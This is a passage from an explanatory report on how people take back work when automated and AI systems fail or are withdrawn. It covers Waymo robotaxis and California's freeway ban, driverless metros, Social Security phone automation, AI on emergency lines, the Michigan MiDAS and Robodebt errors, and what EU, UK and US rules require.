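Regulators have since changed pilot training. Since March 2019, the US Federal Aviation Administration has required airline pilots to practise full stalls, recovery from extreme positions and hand flying without reliable airspeed in a simulator. That rule owed at least as much to another crash in 2009, near Buffalo, New York. European rules require similar training. In 2022 the US agency also advised airlines to give pilots regular opportunities to fly by hand on ordinary flights.

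Pilots can do this during a climb or an approach, but rarely at cruising height, where aircraft may fly only 1,000 feet above one another and airlines normally keep the autopilot on. Pilots can therefore rehearse the situation of flight 447 only in a simulator. A simulator can reproduce the fault but is less good at reproducing the surprise, because a pilot who comes for stall training expects a stall.

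### Vehicles with nobody at the wheel

A driverless taxi can't rely on its passengers to take over, because they may be asleep, drunk or too young to drive. Often it has no passengers. Hatlestad (2026) reports in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*, an article for a climate campaign, that Waymo drove nearly half of its 121 million miles in California over 18 months without a passenger.

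A driverless car that needs help usually gets it from a remote human assistant. Waymo's cars requested this kind of help during the San Francisco blackout. If a parked lorry blocks the lane, for example, the assistant may suggest a path across a solid line, and the car checks whether it can follow that path safely.

Steering the car remotely would give the assistant more control but require a fast connection. If the picture arrives half a second late and the command takes another quarter of a second, a car at 50 km/h moves about 10 metres before it responds. If the connection fails, nobody is driving. Advice can arrive late without causing a crash because the car still monitors the road and brakes by itself.

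However, an assistant who can only give advice can't take over. She can't move the car if its software has crashed or rejects her suggestion, so the car has to reach a safe state by itself, and somebody has to be able to travel to it afterwards.

Drivers do jobs besides driving. A US driver whose lorry breaks down has to put warning devices, such as reflective triangles, on the road behind it, and a driverless lorry has nobody to do this. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that the federal regulator now lets operators of driverless lorries use beacons on the cab when a lorry stops on a highway shoulder. The president of a drivers' association objected that this relaxes safety standards. A beacon can start flashing at once, but it gives approaching drivers less warning distance than a triangle placed well behind the trailer.

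### The new UN rules

The UN's vehicle forum adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). There are two texts because countries belong to different vehicle agreements. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month, but one of the texts, Regulation 185, will take longer. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object.

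The other text is a global technical regulation, which the United States helped to write but which has no direct force there. The *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, explains that each country is expected to begin its own process for adopting all or part of such a text, and has to give its reasons if it decides it can't.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Regulation 185 relies less on pass-or-fail tests than on a manufacturer's safety management, its written case that the vehicle is safe and its monitoring of vehicles in use. A vehicle that can't continue must reach a "mitigated risk condition". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises draft guidance in which this means a full stop with the parking brake on. The examples include stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving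 the highway and driving to the nearest parking space.

Some of those places are much safer than others. The engineering standards body SAE wants the guidance to make clear that a system must aim for a safe location whether or not it relies on a person to take over, according to a summary of SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). But SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on reporting, argues that manufacturers do not have to report a vehicle that stops successfully in an unsafe place, because the regulation does not define "unsafe place". If regulators accept that reading, a car that stops in a live traffic lane would not count as having failed to reach the required condition.

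A car park is an easier place for an automated car to stop. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifts an annual limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type for cars that park themselves at no more than 30 km/h. If one of these cars stops because of a problem, a person can switch it to manual mode and drive it away. The operating manual must define every role needed for safe operation and who is responsible, so that somebody is there to deal with a stopped car.

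### Waymo on the freeways

On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. The department considered them "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). Waymo pointed out that nobody was hurt in the construction zone incidents, and also suspended freeway rides in its other cities.

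The cars apparently did not recognise that they had reached a limit. Seven Waymo cars had driven between the cones into closed lanes in May, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Waymo then explained in its recall notice that its cars might fail to recognise a construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. The company updated the software and resumed freeway rides in July. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV noted the November incidents happened despite these corrections. Extra remote assistants can't solve this problem, because a car does not request help when it detects nothing wrong.

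The Waymo on Interstate 280 had no driver for the officers to signal to. Several officers used their cars to block it until it stayed back, and the highway patrol had no communication with the company about the incident, according to Freedom Bunker. Another draft of the UN guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, suggests that a car may respond to an officer's instructions by handing control to the person aboard who acts as its fallback, but a driverless taxi has no such person.

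Since July 2026, a California law, Assembly Bill 1777, has required each car to have a device that lets responders talk to remote staff, in addition to the telephone line. Emergency officials can also send an electronic message telling a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company has two minutes to pass the order to its fleet. Such a message could help firefighters at a burning building, but it is of little use to an officer who has a few seconds to stop one car on a freeway.

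The ban affected only the driving that the cars had done badly. Freedom Bunker reports that rules the DMV adopted in April allow such targeted restrictions, and that Waymo could keep carrying passengers on city streets. On freeways, people took the work back, and the company continued testing with trained specialists behind the wheel. The ban remains until Waymo shows that it has corrected the faults.

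### Floods and railway tracks

A week after the ban, during the San Francisco storm, the cars had the opposite problem and stopped in places where they were in the way. One stood in the road and told its rider to stay inside, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco* (2026). Earlier in the year, a Waymo car drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. The company recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles and updated their software, but another car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta.

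A car that drives into deep water endangers its passengers, but one that stops in front of it may block an ambulance. Making the cars more cautious could keep them out of the water but leave them blocking the road, so they also need to find somewhere out of the way to wait, or turn round while the road behind them is still clear. Advice to stay inside the car is sensible beside moving traffic but dangerous if the water is rising, so somebody has to know which situation the passengers are in.

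On 16 November, a Waymo car in San Diego stopped on tram tracks as the crossing gates came down. Its two passengers got out. The empty car then reversed through a gate and broke its rear window, according to a security guard's account on local television, relayed by the Bosnian site Mondo. Nobody was hurt, and a Waymo employee later drove the car away. The transit agency is investigating. Waymo did not answer questions about the incident from the public broadcaster KPBS (*Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*, 2026).

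Reversing through the gate was probably the right decision by then. Rail safety campaigns give human drivers much the same advice, because a broken gate matters far less than a collision with a train. If the car made a mistake, it more likely did so earlier, when it entered the crossing without enough room to leave. The cause is still unknown, as is whether a remote assistant was involved.

A remote assistant would have had little time to help. Crossing gates often come down less than a minute before the train arrives. If an assistant took ten seconds to open the request and twenty to understand the pictures, much of that time would be gone before the car began to move. The car needs its own hard rule never to enter a crossing unless it can see room on the far side. It could still break down on the tracks, so the railway also needs a quick way to stop the trains.

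### Driverless metros

Stopping is usually safe for a driverless metro train. These trains rely on conventional signalling and control software, not AI. The signalling keeps each train a safe distance from the next, and no other traffic uses the track. If a train loses contact with the control system, it brakes and can stand still for hours with little danger of a collision.

Passengers can't wait long in a stopped train, because a crowded carriage gets hot and somebody may fall ill. In July 2014, Vancouver's driverless SkyTrain stopped twice in one week after failures at its control centre, and some passengers forced the doors open and walked along the tracks. Once people are on the tracks, the operator has to keep the trains stationary and may have to cut the power, which can make everyone else wait longer.

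Suppose 20 trains stop between stations and a team of four needs an hour to evacuate each one. With 20 staff, the operator has five teams, and the last passengers get out after four hours. A driver on each train could at least talk to the passengers, and might be able to take the train slowly to the next station. A metro without drivers still needs staff along the line who can reach a train on foot, though they may rarely have to.

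### Crash rates and mass failures

Supporters of robotaxis can reply that the cars crash less often than human drivers. Waymo claims 95 per cent fewer serious crashes and 82 per cent fewer crashes that cause injuries, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). Accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled last year while the fleet grew, but the number per million miles was falling, according to an analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, also considers the cars safer than human drivers but says they often can't understand context, according to WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026).

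This is a good argument against banning the cars altogether. The percentages are the company's own, but if they are roughly right, withdrawing the service would also do harm, because some passengers would instead travel with drivers who crash more often.

A low crash rate is much weaker evidence of what happens when many cars fail together, because it is an average over all the miles the cars drive, and almost all of those miles are ordinary. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week. If each is about 3.9 miles, the California average that Hatlestad gives, and the cars drive nearly as far again without passengers, the fleet covers roughly 200 million miles a year. If 800 cars each drove 50 miles during an evening blackout, they would cover 40,000 miles, or one in every 5,000 miles the fleet drives that year. Even if they crashed a hundred times as often as usual during the blackout,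 the crash rate for the year would rise by only about 2 per cent.

Many of the harms would not be crashes. A stationary car can delay an ambulance, as one did in the San Francisco blackout, without hitting anything. If Waymo's figures are right, human drivers make more mistakes than its cars, but they mostly make them separately. Eight hundred human drivers are unlikely to stop at dark traffic lights and wait for the same office to answer, and most can move aside when they hear a siren.

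Better evidence exists, but most of it isn't public. Waymo must report to the state how long stoppages last and where its cars stop away from the kerb, but it has redacted both from the public version, according to Hatlestad. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, has told the companies to "Prove it before you deploy it", warning that large numbers of stalled cars could block emergency crews.

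## How does handback work in public services?

An official who takes over a benefit claim usually has more time than a nurse or a driver, but may not know that anything is wrong. The claimant may use up her savings, miss a rent payment or lose her chance to appeal before anyone at the office opens her file.

The official also needs the evidence the system used, the reasons for its decision, and the legal power to reach a different one. If she can only explain the system's decision or run the system again, she hasn't taken over the case. In some countries, the claimant has a legal right to request a different decision.

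Cases come back to officials in three main ways. One person may ask for a human decision. A live caseload may return when the AI system goes down or is withdrawn. An office may also discover that its system was wrong and have to reopen decisions from years before.

### Asking for a person

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) pays retirement and disability benefits. Its national telephone number has automated menus and a chatbot that answers 74 common questions but doesn't decide claims. SSA OIG's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit by the agency's inspector general, reports that automation handled about 300,000 calls a month in fiscal year 2024 and almost 2.9 million a month in fiscal year 2025. FedScoop's *SSA seeks direction for new enterprise AI strategy* reports that the agency's latest list of its AI systems includes only one AI agent, a tool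 for programmers that is not yet in use.

On this phone line, a handback means transferring a call to an employee, which callers can request during business hours. If the expected wait is longer than five minutes, they can hang up, keep their place in the queue and get a callback. The line received about 94 million calls in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. Automation handled 35 million of them and employees handled 33 million. Callers abandoned 23 million, and the other 3 million got a busy signal.

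The agency's main measure of waiting counts anyone who accepts the first offer of a callback as having waited no time, so it leaves out most of the wait. By that measure, the average for June 2025 was 13.3 minutes, but people who stayed on hold that month waited 64.5 minutes, according to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025). Over the whole year, about 24 million of the 33 million callers who reached an employee did so through a callback, after waiting an average of 109 minutes.

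Waits have probably fallen since then. The Social Security Administration (2026) reported an average wait of 0.6 minutes for July 2026, and Newsroom America's *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026) gives 5.6 minutes for the full year. But Foster's *Social Security had about 25 million abandoned calls* (2026) reports that the inspector general was still warning in November that callbacks lower the average. Anyone who accepted a callback could therefore have waited a long time at home despite the 0.6-minute average.

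Some callbacks never happen because the agency cancels any that staff haven't made by the end of the day. Foster explains in *Social Security made about $16 billion in improper payments* that when the agency demands repayment of a benefit, a person who appeals or requests a waiver within 30 days stops it from collecting until it has made a decision. Someone who calls for help on the thirtieth day and waits for a callback that never comes could lose that protection.

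The audit does not include the most useful measure of handback, which would be how many people asked the automated service for an employee and reached one. The agency counts a call as served by automation if the caller completed something in the menus and did not go on to an employee. A caller who got a useless answer and hung up could therefore be among the 35 million, and would be missing from the agency's survey, which is open only to callers who speak to an employee. KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot* describes one caller, John McGing, who could not reach a human.

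A caller who gets through may still reach somebody who can't help. DREDF's *Barriers to Disability Benefits* (2026) draws on interviews with 52 advocates from 32 charities that help people claim disability benefits. According to a summary by PureSource News, the agency sent calls to offices other than the ones people had dialled, and staff there often could not help. Gizmodo's *A Bug at Social Security Admin Has Been Rerouting Phone Calls* mentions a routing fault that kept employees from fully helping only "an extremely small percentage of customers". Advocates mostly meet people whose claims have gone wrong, so they may overestimate how often this happens.

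### Emergency calls

Emergency callers need an answer in seconds, whereas a benefits caller can survive a wait of 109 minutes. Most call centres that use AI therefore put it on the non-emergency line, which handles matters such as noise, graffiti and towed cars. The same dispatchers often answer both lines and have to put non-emergency callers on hold when an emergency call comes in, so taking fewer routine calls should help them answer urgent ones faster.

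According to Kane's *Use of AI for Non-Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs*, calls about towed cars and fire alarms used to take up three hours of every shift in Arlington County, Virginia. The county's system now asks people why they are calling and compares the answer with a list of known topics. If it finds a match, such as storm damage, it asks the caller to confirm the topic and offers to text a link to the right web page. A caller who says no goes to a call-taker. Callers can also leave at several other points and join the queue for a person.

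Kane counts 74,601 of these automated interactions between late May 2024 and mid-February 2025, or about 285 a day. Not all of them solved the caller's problem, because someone without a smartphone can't do much with a link. The county also received 22,167 fewer administrative calls in the first half of 2024 than in the first half of 2022, which is better evidence that the system saved work. But a contractor had taken over the towing notifications between those periods, so the AI did not cause the whole reduction. Kane gives no waiting times for callers who asked for a person.

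The greatest danger is that someone with an emergency rings the non-emergency line. Arlington's greeting tells such callers to hang up and dial 911, the US emergency number, so they have to start again. In Sparks, Nevada, the assistant transfers potentially life-threatening calls straight to a 911 dispatcher. The department wrote its transfer rules with the dispatchers and tested them for four months, according to Police1's *How AI is helping a Nevada police department reduce non-emergency dispatch calls*. Direct transfer is probably the better design, although it depends on the software recognising an emergency from what a frightened caller says first.

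San Diego County's sheriff uses AI to sort non-emergency calls before passing them to a dispatcher or another agency (Figueroa, 2026, *Calif. sheriff's department to answer non-emergency calls with AI*). Officials said the system had diverted nearly 20 per cent of these calls from dispatchers (GovTech, 2026, *San Diego Sheriff Taps AI for Non-Emergency Calls*). If most of the remaining callers still needed a dispatcher, the software delayed them slightly. A twenty-second delay hardly matters for a noise complaint, but it matters if the caller has misjudged how serious the situation is.

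When the AI assistant in Anoka County, Minnesota, transfers a call, the dispatcher gets a transcript to read, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *AI Assistants Erica or Eric to Answer Non-emergency Calls in Anoka County* (2026). The address and the danger should come first, just as the most urgent facts should in the nurse's summary. Employees also review every call the assistant handles alone and may catch an emergency it missed, though not within seconds.

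Some centres use AI on the emergency line itself when one event prompts many calls at once. In New Orleans, an AI agent asks callers whether they are ringing about a known incident. Those who are can receive information, and everyone else goes to a human, according to OPCD's *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* (2026). April Heinze of NENA, a professional association for emergency call centres, told McDowell News' *Emergency assistance* that people who report an emergency should still hear a reassuring human voice. She described similar experiments in which the AI also asks callers whether they know anything that rescuers need.

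A woman trapped in one of the crashed cars would truthfully answer yes if the software asked whether she was calling about the crash, so the system should also ask whether anyone with her is hurt. It should transfer the call if the caller is silent or gives an unclear answer.

If the software fails during such an event, the simplest fallback is to let every call ring through to the dispatchers. But the centre switched the software on because the dispatchers couldn't answer all the calls, so many callers would have to wait. Neighbouring centres could take some of the calls if they had agreed to beforehand. A centre that serves many places needs this agreement most. *Have a non-emergency?* (Norcross, 2026) describes one such centre in Oregon, which takes around 500,000 calls a year for 32 public safety agencies.

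### When a live caseload returns

If the SSA's automated service had stopped in the 2025 fiscal year and everyone who used it had asked for an employee instead, about 4,000 to 5,000 staff would have had to answer 68 million calls rather than 33 million. Many callers could presumably have waited or used the website, but staff could not simply have taken over the automated service's work.

They might also lose their own telephones. Since 2025, all 1,231 of the agency's local offices have used the same telephone platform as the national number, so one fault could stop both the chatbot and calls to staff. Such faults seem to have become rarer. Foster reports two outages on the new platform by June 2026, compared with 13 disruptions on the old one between November 2023 and May 2024.

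The agency has already used some of the staff it might need in an emergency. It lost about 7,500 employees, or 13 per cent, in the year to January 2026, according to CBPP's *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage*. From July 2025 it made about 1,000 local office employees available each day to answer the national number, and the average speed of answer fell from 13.3 to 7.5 minutes within a month. On the days these employees answer phones, they can't serve visitors at their own offices. Foster reports that the agency reassigned nearly 2,600 employees to telephone support in the 2026 fiscal year.

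The Social Security Administration assigned some staff who normally process benefits to answer phones, and employees feared that backlogs would grow, according to Nextgov's *Social Security is directing employees who normally process benefits to answer phones* (2026). Backlogs had not grown by April 2026, when an agency table put the work pending at its processing centres at 4.9 million items, down from 6.2 million a year earlier. These are the agency's own figures, from only two months after the Nextgov report. They suggest that moving staff can work for a while, but an office that does this on ordinary days has fewer staff left to move during an outage.

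When an AI system hands cases back to staff, telephone calls are easier to deal with than claims because the caller can explain what she wants. A claimant may not even know that her claim has stopped. The office has to find each claim, work out how far the system had got and decide how to support the claimant in the meantime.

### One claim, from withdrawal to decision

In this invented example, a mother of two works in a café and receives £800 in benefit on the 28th of each month. Her employer pays February's wages late, so the tax records show £1,900 in March instead of the usual £950. On 12 March the office's AI system detects the increase, puts her next payment on hold and sends her a request for payslips, due by 26 March. On 16 March the office finds a fault in the system and withdraws it. A caseworker takes over her claim, one of thousands handed back to staff.

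The caseworker needs to see the usual payment and its due date, the income figures and their sources, the reason for the hold, and everything the system has sent the claimant. The reason has to be specific, because "income discrepancy" would leave her to start from the beginning. If the file shows that £1,900 arrived in March and that the claimant normally earns £950, she can guess that two months' wages came together and confirm it with one call to the employer. She also needs the authority to release the payment herself, or the claim will have to wait again for a manager.

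The withdrawal also affects several deadlines. The office can decide what to do with each by asking whom it protects:

| Deadline in the invented case | What the office should do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant sends payslips by 26 March | Suspend | Nobody may be able to read them or confirm that they arrived |
| Claimant appeals against an earlier decision by 30 March | Extend | She can't get the reasons until somebody has her file |
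| Office starts collecting an old debt on 1 April | Postpone | The faulty system may have calculated the debt |
| Office pays her on 28 March | Keep | Her rent is still due |
| Office decides the claim within its normal time | Keep, and record any delay | Otherwise the backlog disappears from the statistics |

The office should suspend deadlines for all claimants at once. If people had to apply for more time, those who couldn't get through by phone would lose their rights first. The SSA's 30-day rule has this weakness during an outage, because collection can begin unless the person acts.

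A suspension also needs an end. The office could restart each deadline 14 days after a caseworker writes to the claimant. If deadlines never restarted, some disputes would stay open for years, and a delay can also hurt other people, such as a parent waiting for child maintenance.

### Interim payments

By 28 March the caseworker may not have reached the claim. Suppose the café worker is entitled to £300 this month if her income has doubled, and the full £800 if it hasn't. She is owed at least £300 either way, so the office can pay that without waiting for the payslips.

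Whether to pay the other £500 is a difficult decision. Suppose 1,000 claimants are in the same position and 200 of them really do earn more. Paying everyone in full would overpay those 200 by a total of £100,000, much of which the office could recover later. Paying everyone only £300 would leave the other 800 households short by a total of £400,000 in the month the rent is due. Full payment seems the better choice for people whose identity and past claims the office has already checked.

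Interim payments can create new debts, and someone who has spent the money may struggle to repay it. The office should tell claimants which part they may have to repay, recover it slowly, and consider writing off small sums when the error was its own. New applicants are harder to handle because fraudsters can invent identities and will hear quickly that an office is paying without full checks. The office would limit its losses by checking new applicants' documents in person and then making a smaller payment.

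Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age, shows both the need for handback and its risk. New claimants normally wait about five weeks for their first payment, but they can ask for an advance, which they repay from later payments. The Department for Work and Pensions has used a machine-learning model to flag requests for advances that might be fraudulent, which staff then review. During that review, a genuine claimant may lack the money she needs to live on until her first payment. Such a service would benefit from a limit on how long a flagged request can wait for a person to review it.

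An office might prefer to hold payments and promise to backdate them, but the back pay could be slow to arrive. Foster reports that in September 2024 the SSA had 2.5 million underpayments pending in Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for people with little money. Employees had not taken the steps needed to pay 1.1 million of these, worth about $291 million in total or roughly $265 each, so many people were still waiting for money the agency already owed them.

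### Reopening old decisions: Michigan

Switching off a faulty system stops new mistakes, but the old decisions remain in force until someone reopens them. Two well-known cases show how long correcting those decisions can take. Both involved rule-based automation rather than modern AI, so they are evidence about correcting mass errors, not about how often an AI system would make them.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MiDAS to detect fraud by people claiming benefits. The agency later told auditors that the system's programmed steps included marking a claim, creating an issue that established the overpayment and the penalty, and sending the worker a questionnaire (Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2023).

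Between late 2013 and mid-2015, MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud. According to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), a first state review of some of these cases found that the system was wrong in 93 per cent of those examined. Innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that the agency said in autumn 2015 that employees would start checking the system's findings, and that a state audit the next year found the agency still needed to explain its accusations better. People who don't know what they are accused of can't easily send evidence against it.

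The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency then reviewed about 28,000 more cases. By May 2017 it had reversed 47.5 per cent of the cases it had examined that year and expected to finish by the end of July, according to *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Some people therefore waited more than three years for a correction. If the two reviews covered different cases, and each review's error rate held for its whole group, MiDAS wrongly accused about 37,000 people, or seven in ten of those it flagged.

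Such a review needs many trained staff. At two hours a case, 53,633 cases would take about 107,000 hours, or a year's work for 67 officials. Meanwhile, new claims keep arriving, and the officials who know the rules best are probably already deciding them.

### Reopening old decisions: Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme was meant to recover overpaid benefits. It began as a pilot in early 2015 and ran in several versions until late 2019, according to Services Australia, the agency that pays the country's benefits. The software spread a person's annual income evenly over the year and compared the result with the income they had reported while claiming.

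Averaging produced false debts for anyone whose income varied. Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in the first half of a tax year, then loses her job and claims benefit for the second half. She correctly reports no income during the claim. Averaging gives her A$1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 of income during her 13 fortnights on benefit. To disprove this, she has to find old payslips that show when she worked.

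Australia's Robodebt scheme raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, according to *Accountability and justice*, a paper that argued for a public inquiry. The government pursued about 381,000 of these people for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted the inquiry's finding that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

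Correcting the debts took almost as long as creating them. A 2019 ruling found the scheme unlawful, and in 2020 the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement with the victims. Yet according to The New Daily (2023), almost 200,000 people were still affected in October 2022, three years after the ruling and more than seven years after the pilot began.

Reviewing 433,000 people's debts at two hours per person would have taken about 540 officials a full year. If the method is at fault, an office can avoid much of this work by cancelling every debt based on it, without deciding each case again. Michigan's agency couldn't safely have done this, because the later review confirmed 52.5 per cent of its fraud findings. However, it could have stopped collecting from everybody while staff reviewed the cases. This would have delayed some repayments from fraudsters but spared thousands of people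 from paying money they didn't owe.

An office also shouldn't wait for people to appeal. Many will have paid to end the matter, missed the deadline or assumed that the government was right. The office has to find the affected decisions itself, contact the people concerned and return their money without making them apply. People who have moved since the decision, perhaps because of a debt, will be the hardest to reach.

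With fixed rules, officials could at least find the affected decisions by searching for debts based on averaging. A fault in a machine-learning model may affect some claimants and not others for reasons that nobody can state as a rule. The office may then have to run the old claims through a corrected system to see which results change, and give those cases to staff first. It can do this only if it has kept the information the original system used for each decision.

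## What do laws and standards require?

The European Commission's *Article 26* text of the AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to keep the logs for a suitable period of at least six months. Mistakes can take longer than that to correct. Michigan's agency was still reversing false fraud findings more than three years after its software began to make them. If a public office in the EU made the same mistake with AI but kept its logs for only six months, it might no longer have the records to find out why the system had accused somebody.

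Four questions help to compare the rules on handback: must people be able to stop the system, must it stop safely, must somebody be ready to take over its work, and must the organisation test these arrangements? Rules written for AI deal mostly with stopping. Resilience rules, which aim to keep a service going through any disruption, deal more with continuing the work but seldom mention AI. The clearest exception is the right to human intervention in data-protection law.

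### Seven rules compared

The AI Act will apply to companies that supply high-risk systems and organisations that use them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK version apply to almost every organisation that handles personal data. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025.

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) sets minimum practices for US federal agencies using "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. Vought, who runs the White House budget office, issued it as memorandum M-25-21. Two other texts are voluntary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, and ISO/IEC published the specification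 *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200) in 2024.

| Rule | Able to stop? | Safe stop? | Someone ready to take over? | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, once the duties begin | Yes | Partly: trained overseers | Partly: the system, not the takeover |
| GDPR, Article 22 | No | No | Partly: a person reviews one decision on request | No |
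| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | No | No | Partly: as in the EU | No |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Yes | Partly: a fail-safe when practicable | Partly: human review and appeal when appropriate | Partly: the AI and its operators |
| DORA | Partly: firms must be able to cut network connections | Partly: plans to contain the damage | Partly: continuity plans, often based on machines | Yes, at least yearly |
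| NIST framework (voluntary) | Yes | Yes | Partly: contingency processes | Partly: safe failure |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 (voluntary) | Yes | Yes | Partly: a controller, who may be a machine | Yes |

None of the seven requires an organisation to keep enough people to do the system's work.

### What the AI Act requires

Under the European Commission text, Article 14 requires a stop button and a safe halt only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a supplier has some room to decide what kind of control a particular system needs.

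Article 15 of the EU AI Act permits backups but does not require them. High-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Under the European Commission's *Article 15* text, suppliers "may" achieve this through redundancy, which "may" include backup or fail-safe plans. Even a fail-safe plan could simply stop the system, since Recital 75, an explanatory passage reproduced by the German data-protection firm DATUREX, describes such plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

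Article 26 comes closest to a rule on staffing. A hospital that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight of it to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A nurse might meet that test if she can tell when the insulin software is wrong and override it. The article does not require her to know how to work out the dose by hand, nor does it require the hospital to have enough nurses for thirty patients. It also lets the hospital decide how to organise its own resources for oversight.

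The same article could cause a mass handback. If an organisation has reason to think that a system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend the system and tell the supplier and the authorities. In the invented claims office, a suspension would return 800 claims a day to staff who can close 200. The office would have obeyed the law, but the article has no rule on who would then decide the claims.

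According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, public bodies, private providers of public services and users of certain credit and insurance systems must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. The assessment must cover what they will do if a risk occurs. A benefits office could include its handback plan in this assessment, and a regulator could reasonably ask for one. But the duty does not apply to systems in specified critical infrastructure, where an interruption may do harm fastest.

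Suppliers must test their systems against the Act's requirements before selling them, and those tests should include the stop function. *Article 15*, a checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists reports of tests under difficult or imperfect conditions as evidence of robustness. These tests cover the machine, but a supplier can't test in its own laboratory whether a hospital's night shift would answer an alert.

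### Later dates and older systems

The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as deciding who receives benefits or sorting emergency calls, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

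Many older systems will be exempt for longer. If a company lawfully sells one copy of a triage program to a private clinic in November 2027, it can keep selling the same program in 2029 without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The exemption may help suppliers less if they update their models often, since an update could count as a significant change.

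One training duty already applies, but the omnibus weakened it. Suppliers and users of AI must now take steps to help their staff understand AI, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level of understanding.

For cars, aircraft and trains, the AI Act's high-risk duties mostly do not apply directly. Instead, the European Union plans to write requirements matching Articles 8 to 15 into the laws for those sectors. These articles include the stop function (Article 14) but not the duty to assign competent people (Article 26). In 2026 the EU moved industrial machinery to the same arrangement. The new machinery rules must reflect Articles 8 to 15 and four others, on quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports, but the list again omits Article 26. Sector laws can have their own staffing rules, as aviation has for pilots, but moving AI requirements into sector law does not by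 itself add the Article 26 duty.

For medical devices, the Commission can relax some of the AI Act's duties where device law gives at least equal protection. This power does not extend to Article 26, so a hospital will still have to assign competent overseers even if the device's manufacturer has fewer requirements to meet.

### The right to human intervention

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such decisions if a contract makes them necessary, the person explicitly consents or a law authorises them. In the first two cases, the person can obtain human intervention, explain their side and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, as it may for a benefit claim, that law must provide suitable safeguards.

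The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles. They let organisations make significant automated decisions in more circumstances, but keep tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if no person had a meaningful part in it, so it would still count if a clerk approved whatever appeared on the screen.

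This right shows that rules on automated systems cover more than stopping them. European data-protection authorities expect the reviewer to have the authority and ability to change the decision, which is much of what a handback needs. The right also covers systems that the AI rules leave out, because Article 22 applies to automated decisions whatever the technology. M-25-21 excludes systems whose behaviour people have defined entirely by rules, and the AI Act has a similar exclusion. Michigan's MiDAS and Australia's Robodebt both followed fixed rules.

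However, Article 22 of the GDPR protects one person at a time, and only after a decision. If the system fails before it decides a claim, the claimant has nothing to contest. An organisation normally has a month to respond to a request under the GDPR, and can take two more months for complex ones. If the café worker lived in the EU and objected to the hold on her payment on 12 March, a reply on 11 April would meet the deadline but arrive two weeks after she needed the money. Article 22 also doesn't specify how many reviewers the office should have if 4,000 people object at once.

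### The United States

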